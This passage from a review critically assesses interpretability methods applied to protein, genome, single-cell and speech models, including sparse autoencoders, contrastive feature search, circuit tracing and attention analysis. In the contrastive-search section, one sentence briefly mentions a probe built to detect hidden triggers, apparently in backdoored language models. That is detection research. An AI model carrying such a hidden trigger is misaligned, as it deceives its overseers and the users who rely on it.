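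A probe like this has the advantage that a biologist can look up the features with the largest weights. Adams and colleagues used the probes to identify sequence patterns already known to affect these properties, which suggests that the probes relied on biologically relevant patterns. Some predictive features had no known function, and for these they proposed roles in mechanisms that biologists haven't yet described, as hypotheses to test in a laboratory.

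In August 2025, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a similar study, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, in the journal *PNAS*. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the SAE expands a list of, say, 480 numbers to about 20,000. The team used Claude to compare features with what biologists know about each protein. The features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

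MIT News called this the first use of SAEs on protein language models, but Simon and Zou's preprint had appeared nine months before the journal article. James Fraser, a biophysicist at the University of California, San Francisco, more accurately described the work as one of a group of similar papers from around the same time. This suggests that several groups took the idea from language-model research at once. Fraser also objected to "AI interpreting AI" in an interview with Lius for *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Fraser thinks it is very hard to work out directly what the features reveal. The objection has some merit, because Claude's descriptions draw on the same annotations as the database scores and so don't provide a separate check.

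### Evo 2 and contrastive feature search

Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 26 of the genome model Evo 2, using an even mix of DNA from organisms with and without cell nuclei. The layer produces 4,096 numbers for each position in the DNA, and the SAE rewrites them using 32,768 features. The researchers reported features for protein-coding DNA, the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, RNA molecules that help build proteins, and DNA derived from viruses. More surprisingly, some features matched helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes.

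To find such features, the Evo 2 team used a method called contrastive feature search. The usual procedure starts with a feature and asks what it means. Contrastive search starts with a concept that the model probably had to learn and looks for the matching features. For coding DNA, it works as follows:

1. Run a long stretch of annotated DNA through the model, and record the strength of all 32,768 features at every position.
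2. Average each feature's strength over the coding positions, and do the same for the non-coding positions.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Keep the features with the largest differences, perhaps ten of them.
5. Test those features against annotations, using a measure such as F1.

The invented numbers below show why the subtraction is necessary.

| What the feature responds to | Average in coding DNA | Average in non-coding DNA | Difference |
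|---|---|---|---|
| Any bacterial DNA | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Coding DNA | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| A rare repeat | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

A researcher who looked only at coding DNA would choose the bacterial feature, because it is the most active there. Subtraction almost cancels it out and leaves the coding feature ranked first. MacDiarmid and colleagues also used subtraction to build their probe for hidden triggers, but they subtracted averages of raw activations. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* has since applied contrastive search to the protein model ESM-2 to find features for the parts of proteins that bind RNA.

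The method can find features only for concepts that researchers have already annotated. It can also pick up features that track other differences between the two groups. For example, coding DNA generally contains more of the letters G and C, so a feature that only tracks those letters could rank highly. The final test is therefore essential, and it is more convincing on genomes that were not used in the search.

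*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages (viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterial genome), is one such outside test. It tested Evo 2's prophage feature on every genome in its test set. The feature activated cleanly on prophage regions in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated on unrelated regions. The label is therefore partly right, but anyone who saw only the clean examples would overestimate how reliable the feature is.

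### Do features predict better than raw activations?

An SAE cannot add information to the activations it receives. At best, it makes that information easier for a simple classifier to use. A fair test therefore compares a classifier trained on the SAE's features with one trained on the same model's raw activations. The evidence from such comparisons is limited.

*LAMBDA* came close to this comparison. With some processing to group nearby activations, the single prophage feature scored 0.636 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 did better, at 0.680, but 0.636 is a good score for a single feature that nobody had trained to find prophages.

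*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* reports stronger results, though against different baselines. The researchers used the features that GPT-5 had labelled to sort 974 enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier given only the identities of the 64 most active features in each enzyme was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a classifier based on counts of three-letter sequences and 80.5% for BLAST. Adding the strengths of the features raised the SAE result to 85.6%.

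The features were most useful where BLAST failed. BLAST found no similar training protein for 123 of the enzymes, and for 62.1% of these the correct class was among the feature-based classifier's top five guesses. In a harder test, the researchers removed an entire class of enzymes from training and had the classifier predict only the broad type of reaction, out of seven. It was right 47.7% of the time using the features, compared with 26.6% using three-letter sequences. However, the main benchmark didn't include a classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the SAE and how much from the protein model.

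The same work lists 169,859 possible enzymes among poorly understood proteins. The researchers found them by searching the proteins' existing annotations for words associated with enzymes, not by using the SAE.

*PairSAE* has a similar problem with its comparison. It studies Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also predicts how tightly the molecules bind. Boltz-2 keeps one list of numbers for each position and another for each pair of positions, so a complex with 300 positions has 90,000 pairs. Separate features for every pair would be unmanageable, so the researchers compressed the pair data into a short summary of each position's role and trained an SAE whose features had to reconstruct both kinds of list.

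At the better of the two Boltz-2 layers studied, 29.1% of the database concepts had an SAE feature with an ordinary F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for ESM-2's neurons. But ESM-2 is a different model that trained only on sequences, whereas Boltz-2 learned from structures, so the gap could come from the SAE, from Boltz-2 or from both. Boltz-2's own neurons would have been a better baseline.

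*PairSAE* also used 291 of the 16,384 features to predict binding strength, and accounted for about 53% of the variation. The target values were Boltz-2's own estimates, so this result helps to explain the model but doesn't show how well the features predict real binding. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer activated on the small molecules that bind to the proteins. These molecules have few annotations, so database scores are least informative for these features, and the researchers couldn't determine what they meant.

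### Changing the model

Interventions can show whether a model uses a feature. Simon and Zou's steering test on the collagen pattern included a useful control. Steering the collagen features had changed the prediction three positions along, but raising features that respond to glycine in general changed it only at the steered position. So the effect came from the repeating pattern, not from a general push towards glycine. With a longer sequence, the effect faded by about the fifth repeat. The PREreview reviewers pointed out that this pattern is easy to see in the sequence itself, and asked how steering would work for something more complex, such as a whole family of enzymes.

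In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) intervened on a much larger ESM-2 model with 3 billion weights. The program ESMFold uses this model's activations to predict a protein's structure. The team replaced the activations with an SAE's reconstruction and compared the predicted structures with experimentally determined ones. The average error was 3.2 ångströms with the reconstruction, 3.1 with the original activations and 15.1 when they removed the activations.

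This is strong evidence that the SAE preserved what ESMFold needs, because the error was measured against experimental data. But it tests only the reconstruction as a whole, so the error would be the same even if every label on the individual features were wrong.

It is also unclear how far features from ESM-2 explain the folding itself, which happens in a further 48 blocks of ESMFold. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) compares activations in these two parts of ESMFold using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average similarity was only 0.14 between ESM-2 and the folding blocks, compared with 0.65 among the folding blocks. The researchers therefore trained separate SAEs on the folding blocks and asked what those features add to what ESM-2 already provides.

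### Tracing circuits in protein models

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) went beyond single features and applied the circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues to the smallest ESM-2. Its system, ProtoMech, uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input rather than reconstructing one set of activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at each layer also help predict the outputs of all later layers.

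Tsui and colleagues replaced ESM-2's neuron blocks with these features and measured how well a probe on the final output still performed. The probe identified a protein's family in one set of tasks and predicted how mutations affect the protein's function in the other. They then searched for the smallest set of features sufficient for each task. The table gives average scores for this method and for a version that treats each layer separately.

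| Version of the model | Protein family (F1) | Effect of mutations (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cross-layer, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Cross-layer, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Layer by layer, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Layer by layer, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The circuits averaged 150 features for protein families and 167 for mutations, less than 1% of the total. This small size is more interesting than the share of the original model's performance they recovered, which averaged 79% for protein families and 74% for mutations, because the search could stop once a circuit reached 70%. The cross-layer design helped a great deal with protein families but only slightly with mutations. The full model was clearly better on average, but some circuits outperformed it, including 37% of those for mutations. Tsui and colleagues attribute this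 to the removal of noise.

The replacement also covers only part of the computation. Tsui and colleagues kept the original model's attention head outputs, because errors built up and performance fell substantially when they replaced those too. The circuits therefore do not explain how information moves between positions.

One of the circuits identifies protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. A feature in the first layer responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds a feature in the third layer that responds to histidine–arginine–aspartate, a sequence of three amino acids that kinases need for catalysis. In the fifth layer, separate features respond to the site that binds ATP (the source of the phosphate) and to a loop that holds ATP in place. The steps from single amino acids to functional sites are plausible, and each matches known biology. But Tsui and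 colleagues interpreted the features by hand and chose examples partly because annotations were available, so the match is less impressive than it would be for randomly chosen circuits.

Tsui and colleagues also examined GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds antibodies, using measurements of its mutants from an earlier laboratory study. One harmful mutation, which replaces the tryptophan at position 43, switched off two of the model's features and weakened a third. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of binding and stability. But the two features that switched off detect tryptophan, so they would have switched off whatever the model had learned about binding. The weakened feature, which responds to contacts between water-avoiding amino acids, is better evidence. A good control would be a mutation that removes a tryptophan without harming the protein.

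*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looks for a mechanism already familiar from language models by studying how ESM-3 and ESM-C, two newer protein models, detect repeated stretches of sequence. In ESM-C, about a quarter of the model's components were enough to reproduce 85% of the behaviour. Repeats in real proteins are often inexact, and the circuit for inexact repeats also worked on exact and artificial ones. The circuits for exact and artificial repeats did not generalise in the same way. Language-model researchers may likewise find only part of a mechanism if they test it on tidy examples.

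### Laboratory measurements

In a deep mutational scan, biologists make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. These measurements don't depend on database annotations, so they are a good test of features labelled with those annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses scans to test features that match annotations such as kinase domains and ATP-binding sites. For each mutation, it counts the positions where the mutation pushes a feature below its normal level. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory, even though the features were trained without the scans.

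This is some of the best evidence that features track something biologically important, but it is a correlation, and ESM-2 was already good at predicting which mutations are harmful. A harmful mutation may disturb many activations at once, in which case a count of almost any features would show the same trend. Comparing the labelled features with an equal number of unlabelled ones would help settle this.

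Laboratory data is a less independent check on a model's features when the model has already trained on that data. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* relates SAE features to the temperatures at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. The researchers had first fine-tuned ESM-2 on measured temperatures, and they acknowledge that the SAE's features are not independent of this training. Features that track temperature are therefore expected, but they can still help explain how the fine-tuned model makes its predictions.

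New experiments would be most valuable for steering, because a steered model proposes proteins that may never have existed. Tsui and colleagues used their circuits to design variants of seven proteins, each with at most five mutations. They scored the variants with a second neural network, trained on data from mutational scans, but did not make them. Cross-layer circuits matched or beat layer-by-layer circuits in 20 of 28 comparisons, and both kinds did better than random mutations. For green fluorescent protein, the layer-by-layer circuits did better on all four measures. The scoring network had the same design and training procedure as the probes used to find the circuits, so it may share their errors. A variant could then score well because of those errors without working in a cell.

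## What happened when single-cell models were tested against known gene regulation?

Tsui and colleagues scored their protein designs with another neural network. Researchers who study models of cells can use real measurements instead, because biologists have already reduced the activity of thousands of genes, one at a time, and recorded what else changed. Experiments like these are one reason some researchers consider biology the best place to test interpretability methods.

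A single-cell model trains on counts of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes. Geneformer and scGPT, the two that researchers have studied most closely, were each trained on tens of millions of cells. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity level. Both learn by predicting missing information about the cell. Both sort cells into types well, but biologists also want to know whether they have learned gene regulation, meaning which genes control which others.

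Regulation is hard to learn from this kind of data. Suppose genes A and B tend to be active in the same cells, a pattern called co-expression. A may encode a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, and B may be one of its targets. Alternatively, a third gene may control both, or cells may need both to divide. A model can predict B from A equally well in each case. To tell the cases apart, a biologist can turn A down and see whether B changes, although the effect may pass through other genes.

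### Does attention reveal regulation?

The developers of both models presented attention as a way to find gene networks, and other researchers began to use it that way. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The question came from language research, where researchers had already found that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what matters in the input.

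The main data came from using CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene, on more than 640,000 cells of a leukaemia cell line called K562. For each gene turned down, Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention between that gene and every other gene to predict which others would change.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that didn't. Suppose genes A and B changed, C, D and E did not, and the attention scores rank them A, C, B, D, E. Pairing each changed gene with each unchanged one gives six pairs. The changed gene ranks higher in every pair except B and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

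The table compares attention with correlation between genes and with measures of individual genes. The second cell line, RPE1, comes from the retina.

| Score used to predict which genes change | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene varies between cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene measures combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
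| Change from adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

An AUROC of 0.70 is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but in K562 each of the three single-gene measures scored between 0.81 and 0.88 without any neural network. These measures rank the genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so they contain no information about which genes control which. They score well because some genes change easily after almost any disturbance.

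Attention added nothing to the single-gene measures, as the last row of the table shows. Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with five that did not but had similar average activity, variability and share of zero counts. Attention scored 0.609 on this matched set and again added nothing to the single-gene measures. Whether attention did better than correlation depended on the experiment. It did better in RPE1 cells, but in K562 cells where experimenters had increased gene activity instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

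Attention in early layers partly matches known interactions between proteins, and attention in later layers partly matches TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they control. It is unclear how much of the match with TRRUST just reflects how active each gene is. One analysis in the study removed about 76% of the signal by correcting for this, while another left 97% intact, so neither figure deserves much weight.

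Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST and removed the top-ranked ones, which looked like the model's "regulatory" heads. Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 left the AUROC at 0.703 or 0.704. Removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant drop. Removing 20 random heads caused a statistically significant drop to 0.697.

This result may reflect which layers the heads were in, rather than show that the "regulatory" heads do nothing special. The test scored attention, not the model's predictions, and its baseline AUROC of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13. If the scores came from that layer, switching off heads in later layers could not have affected them. Agreement with TRRUST is strongest in late layers, whereas a random set of heads includes early ones, so position alone could explain the difference.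 Scoring from layer 13 would also explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly at the baseline.

The study also lacks a positive control, a case of known regulation in which the same tests succeed. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and notes that no method provides one at genome-wide scale. The tests did detect pairwise signals for 7 of 18 transcription factors, so they can find some regulatory information.

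The preprint's title said that attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". *BMC Genomics* published the study in July 2026 as *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The published subtitle fits the evidence better because it claims only that attention scores add nothing to single-gene features for predicting which genes a perturbation affects.

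### What the sparse autoencoders found

Attention is only one part of a transformer, so regulatory knowledge could be elsewhere. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (March 2026), Kendiukhov looked for it in the activations. The resulting atlas covers more than 107,000 features from every layer of Geneformer and scGPT.

That total mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers got its own SAE with 4,608 features, for a total of 82,944, and all but 419 activated at least occasionally. A concept that appears in several layers is therefore counted several times. The claim that Geneformer packs over 82,000 concepts into 1,152 dimensions has the same problem, since it compares the features from all 18 layers with the dimensions of one layer. Kendiukhov set each layer's dictionary at four times its 1,152 dimensions.

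Kendiukhov labeled each feature by checking whether the 20 genes that activated it most strongly overlapped with a known pathway or other gene set more than chance would predict. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of features had at least one match, with higher rates in Geneformer than in scGPT. Features for cell division and DNA repair, for example, responded to well-known genes for those processes.

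However, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) found in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that random features matched known pathways at least as often as trained ones. They replaced the learned dictionary with random directions and set negative values to zero, as an SAE does. This tests the dictionary itself, which Simon and Zou's protein baseline did not. Fewer than 5% of the SAE features reappeared when the team trained a second SAE. A match rate of 29–59% is therefore poor evidence that the atlas has found the model's own concepts.

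Interventions gave some better evidence for Geneformer. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-labelled features one at a time, predictions for genes linked to the feature's label typically changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so both groups changed about equally. But the scGPT test may have missed a real effect, because it gave every gene the same activity level when the real values from an earlier step were unavailable.

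The atlas's main negative result came from the knockdown data. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors, and recorded which features in layer 11 changed. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, so the features do respond to knockdowns. But the features that changed corresponded to the factor's known targets in TRRUST for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, compared with the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

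The test itself may explain part of this shortfall. It used only 20 cells per knockdown and found an average of 2.5 changed features, which left few to compare with a list of targets. TRRUST also covers only a fraction of real regulatory relationships.

### Was the method or the model at fault?

A low score could mean that Geneformer has not learned regulation, or that it has and the SAE failed to find it. The first SAEs were trained only on K562 cells. These cells use a limited range of transcription factors, and an SAE can't learn a feature for something that hardly ever appears in its training data.

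Kendiukhov tested this explanation with a multi-tissue control, keeping Geneformer unchanged but training new SAEs on an equal mix of activations from K562 cells and from immune, kidney and lung cells. If the narrow training data had been the problem, the new SAEs should have produced many more matches.

With a dictionary trained on more varied cells, the number of transcription factors with a specific response at layer 11 rose from 3 to 5 out of 48, or 10.4%. The other three layers tested ranged from 0% to 8.3%. None of the original three factors (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) was among the five. If they had been real discoveries, the new dictionary should have kept at least some of them. Their absence suggests that many of the matches in both tests were due to chance.

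The control makes the choice of training cells an unlikely explanation for the result, but it doesn't rule out other possible faults, including the size of the dictionary, the small number of cells per knockdown and the gaps in TRRUST. It therefore doesn't establish Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model was the bottleneck. To rule out those faults, a researcher would need to run the same procedure on a model known to contain regulatory information and show that the procedure finds that information.

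### Circuits and unlabelled hubs

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) next examined how features affect one another by switching off one feature and measuring how every feature in later layers responds. Two features count as connected if the average change is more than half a standard deviation and goes in the same direction in over 70% of cells. This produced 96,892 connections across both models.

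Some of the connections between features look like textbook biology. Switching off a DNA repair feature in Geneformer's first layer strongly reduced a later feature for the kinetochore, which helps separate chromosomes. This fits with biology, since cells with damaged DNA stop dividing. About 53% of the connections between labelled features joined features that shared at least one label. But Kendiukhov started from the 30 features in each chosen layer with the strongest database matches, and features with dozens of labels can easily share one. A comparison with shuffled pairs would show how far 53% exceeds chance.

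The connections were of little use for predicting experiments. Kendiukhov used them to make predictions about pairs of genes and checked 282,250 of these against the K562 knockdowns. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the predicted and measured sizes were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.038). For 36 of 599 genes (6.0%), the predicted targets were over-represented among the genes that responded, but 5% would pass the threshold used by chance.

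Because the study started from well-labelled features, it also could not show what unlabelled ones do. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, therefore traced all 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 that were active often enough to measure, and found about 1.39 million connections. The median feature had 284 connections, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each.

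Of the 20 most connected features, 8 had no biological label. The earlier selection rule would have excluded all 8, including the third most connected feature in the layer. This demonstrates annotation bias, the same preference for familiar biology that affects database scores for protein features.

Of the 20 most connected features, 12 had labels, including the top two. The other eight were unlabelled, close to the roughly nine expected in a random sample of 20, since about 46% of all the features traced had no label. Whether a feature has a label is therefore little guide to how connected it is, and the paper goes too far in concluding that unannotated hubs dominate the circuit.

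The exhaustive study also found extensive redundancy among features, which can hide a feature's role in ablation tests. Switching off two related features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and switching off three had only about 59%.

Finally, Kendiukhov steered 14 features that track how immune cells mature. Three came from the last layer, and raising any of them moved every immature cell tested towards a mature profile, whereas raising most of the features from earlier layers moved cells away from it. The shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity. Steering random features from the last layer would help show whether the direction of the shift is related to maturation.

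### What other groups found

Kendiukhov is the sole author of all four studies. They share models, cell data and databases, and the later ones reuse the SAEs from the atlas. An error in any of these could affect several results, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. Other groups had trained SAEs on single-cell models by October 2025, although Kendiukhov describes the atlas as the first systematic application. Posner and colleagues cite the attention study as a cautionary tale for scientific discovery, alongside separate evidence about how well the models predict experiments.

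There is also evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability methods. If a model has learned which genes control which, it should predict what happens when an experimenter reduces the activity of one of them. In *Nature Methods* in 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported that deep-learning models did not yet outperform simple linear baselines at this task. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, cite this benchmark and two others as evidence that single-cell models do not consistently beat simpler methods.

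The best defence of the models is recent work, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which pretrained models show clearer gains on metrics that account for technical noise. The models also do well at other tasks for sensible reasons. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced cell-type predictions back to individual genes, the most influential genes matched known markers of each cell type far better than the most active genes did. But a model can recognise a T cell from its marker genes without having learned what switches those genes on.

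Zhang and colleagues help to explain how models can predict gene activity without learning gene regulation. They trained their own models to predict hidden gene activity, then approximated them with a simple formula that used a fixed adjustment for each gene and three numbers describing the whole cell. The formula reproduced about 80% of what the models had learned beyond average gene activity. The most important of these numbers was sequencing depth, a measure of how much RNA the experiment had captured from the cell. In the published scGPT, cell type mattered more than depth, and the three numbers captured less of the model's behaviour. Even so, much of the training task seems to require no knowledge of which gene controls which.

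Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in using TRRUST as ground truth. Some transcription factors have many listed targets, so a score can do well by favouring genes with many listed partners. They split the attention between two genes into a part that depends on each gene separately and a part specific to the pair. The first part separated real TRRUST pairs from false ones with an AUROC of 0.80, while the second was close to chance. Counting how many partners each gene has in TRRUST separated the pairs almost perfectly. The match between attention and TRRUST that Kendiukhov found in late layers may therefore contain even less regulatory information than it seemed to.

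Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoided relying on incomplete databases by simulating cells with a known regulatory network of 128 genes. They trained a new copy of scGPT on 8 million simulated cells and added a component from another model, STATE, to predict the effects of perturbations. The combined model had a larger average error than a baseline that always predicts the mean of the perturbed cells (0.855 against 0.606), though it captured the main direction of many responses.

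The researchers then measured how much each perturbed gene's activity contributed to the model's predictions for the other genes, and compared these contributions with the true network. As a baseline, they rewired the network 999 times, keeping each gene's number of connections so that favouring highly connected genes would bring no advantage. The contributions matched the true network better than any rewired one, but the match was modest, and the contributions did not show whether one gene raised or lowered another's activity. The differences between the simulated perturbed and unperturbed cells matched the network much better, so the model had learned only part of the information in the data.

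A second test simulated a biologist who knows little about the true network. For each perturbed gene, the researchers revealed only which of the six most strongly affected genes were its direct targets. Every method beat random targets and shuffled perturbations, which many studies would accept as success, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The methods had identified genes that respond strongly, without distinguishing those that the perturbed gene controls directly.

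## What have speech and medical imaging researchers found?

Speech researchers can test an interpretation against the recording, because software can measure pitch, loudness and spectrum without using the model being studied. Medical imaging researchers can test theirs against diagnoses, expert readings and scans from other hospitals. In both fields, though, many recent studies have relied on another AI model to interpret features.

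### Trained and untrained speech models

In early work, researchers looked for where networks represent phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) studied a network that learns to match spoken captions to pictures. A linear probe recovered phonemes from every layer and did best on the lower recurrent layers. Other groups used similar methods to find phonemes in speech recognisers. None of them reported how well a probe would do on the same network with random weights.

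Two of the three researchers later made that comparison themselves in *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020). They and their co-author ran three speech models, each both trained and untrained. One was a transformer that transcribed speech. The other two were recurrent networks, which process sound moment by moment and carry a memory forward. One transcribed speech, and the other matched captions to pictures.

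They used local probes, which predict the phoneme at one moment from the activations at that moment, and global probes, which pool the activations over a whole utterance and predict which phonemes occur anywhere in it. The score for both is the share of errors the probe removes compared with always giving the most common answer. If that answer is wrong 90% of the time and the probe 45% of the time, the score is 0.5.

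Chrupała and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that can work without training a classifier. It tests whether utterances that sound alike also have similar activations. They measured how alike two utterances sound by counting the changes needed to turn one string of phonemes into the other, dividing by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1. "Cat" and "cut" differ in one phoneme out of three, so their similarity is 0.67.

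Both the local probe and the global methods clearly separated the trained transformer from the untrained one. For the recurrent networks, the local probe scored almost as well on random weights as on trained ones, but the global methods separated the two from the first recurrent layer onwards. Someone using only the local probe, the standard tool at the time, would have concluded that training hardly affects how the recurrent networks represent phonemes.

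The likely reason is that a recurrent network, even with random weights, mixes each moment with the ones before it. This gives a probe useful context, and deeper layers contain more of that context. An untrained transformer mixes in every moment of the recording at once, which doesn't help the probe.

A probe can fail to beat a random baseline even when the model has learned what the probe is testing for. The recurrent speech networks had learned about phonemes, but the local probe was too insensitive to show it. When random copies of BERT matched the trained model on film reviews, the result suggested that the probe had found nothing BERT had learned, but it did not rule out that the probe had missed something. A researcher who gets a null result from one method should therefore try another before drawing conclusions about the model.

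Chrupała and colleagues also checked for a possible confound in the caption model. Captions that sound alike often describe similar pictures, so the activations might reflect the pictures alone. After they accounted for visual similarity, activations in the upper layers still helped predict which captions sounded alike. They recommended running every such analysis on an untrained model too. They credited the observation behind this advice partly to Zhang and Bowman's 2018 work on text models, so this random baseline reached speech research from language research.

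### Sparse autoencoders for sound

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech models. OpenAI's Whisper learned to transcribe and translate speech, while HuBERT learned by predicting hidden stretches of audio. The main analysis used small versions of both, with 768 numbers per layer and 6,144 features per SAE. On average, 50 features were active in each 20-millisecond frame. The SAEs' training audio totaled about 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sounds.

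To measure seed stability, the team trained a second SAE on HuBERT with a different random seed. They counted two features as the same if both were active on more than half of the frames where at least one was. For example, if one feature is active on 100 frames, the other on 80, and both on 70, the overlap is 70/110, or 64%, so they match. Because so few features are active at once, two features would rarely overlap this much by chance.

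The table gives the share of features in the first SAE that had a match in the second, calculated from the team's counts.

| Audio used for the comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Aparin and colleagues say that more than 50% of features remain consistent across seeds, but that holds only for late layers and mostly for speech. Some of the lower figures may be low because a feature that never activates on a given set of recordings can't match anything there. Even so, a feature from HuBERT's first layer is very unlikely to reappear after retraining. The published comparison between seeds doesn't cover Whisper.

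The two models also shared few features. At most 180 of the 6,144 (about 3%) had a counterpart at the same layer of the other model. Olah and colleagues had speculated that similar features appear in different networks. These SAEs offer little support for that, although the two models were trained on different data for different tasks.

The team then tested whether it could erase one vowel and leave the others intact. It used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, ranked the features by how well they distinguished "A" from other vowels, and removed them in that order. After each removal, it trained a new classifier on the remaining features. Removing 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, almost eliminated recognition of "A", but recognition of the other vowels held up until more than 27% of the features were gone.

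This shows some separation between vowels, but far less than one feature per vowel. The result also depends heavily on the classifier: with a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure, because a restricted classifier may miss information that is still there. In the reverse experiment, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. Hundreds of others also carry it, so a researcher who ran only this experiment might wrongly conclude that the model stores the vowel in those one or two features.

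Steering had a more practical use in reducing how often Whisper detects speech in recordings that contain none. The team picked 100 features that predicted these errors and pushed each in the opposite direction. Across three sets of recordings without intelligible speech, the false-detection rate fell from 37% to 11%. On real speech, the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At three times the strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate rose to 98.4%.

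Some of the improvement did not come from the chosen features. Passing the activations through the SAE without any steering had already lowered the average rate to about 30%. A simpler method, which adds the difference between average activations on the two kinds of clip, reached about 22%. Steering with the SAE features did better than either, so the features were useful. However, the team counted false detections using Whisper's own estimate of whether a clip contains speech. Counting the words Whisper invented would provide stronger evidence.

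Aparin and colleagues compared features from Whisper and HuBERT with electrical brain recordings from 19 people listening to audiobooks. They took 1,000 features from each model and tested whether each one predicted the signal at one electrode after some delay. They chose the delays on one part of the recording, tested them on another and corrected for the number of tests. About 10 Whisper features (1%) and 15 HuBERT features (1.5%) passed, many of which responded to particular vowels. The correction makes these few results credible, but the brain also responds to changes in loudness. Running the same test on loudness alone would show whether the features predict the signal any better than loudness does.

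### From a feature to a patient's voice

Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, used an SAE to find out how a speech model detects Parkinson's disease, which can make speech flatter and breathier. Their recordings came from 208 patients and 52 healthy people in Quebec, most of whom described the same picture. They trained a small classifier on top of Whisper and tested it on 32 people, half of them patients. It reached an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 65.9% for a classifier using standard voice measurements.

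With so little data, a large dictionary was out of the question. The researchers used 64 features and applied the SAE once per recording, after the model had combined all the moments into a single list. They then compared every feature with 33 known properties of the speech and the speaker. The strongest match was between feature 61 and spectral flux, which measures how much the sound changes from one moment to the next:

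Φ = average over time of A_t × [average over frequencies of (S_{t+1,f} − S_{t,f})²]

S is the strength of each frequency f at time t, and A is the weight that the model's attention gives to that moment. Clear articulation produces high flux. Flux had a correlation of 0.85 with feature 61 and −0.94 with the model's prediction of disease.

These correlations give the feature a meaning that a speech therapist can measure, which a written label doesn't. Plantinga and colleagues corrected for all 2,112 pairings of features and properties, and report a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ using one recording from each of the 32 speakers. With so few speakers, a correlation of 0.85 would give a corrected p-value closer to 10⁻⁶, so the published figure looks wrong, but the result is strong either way.

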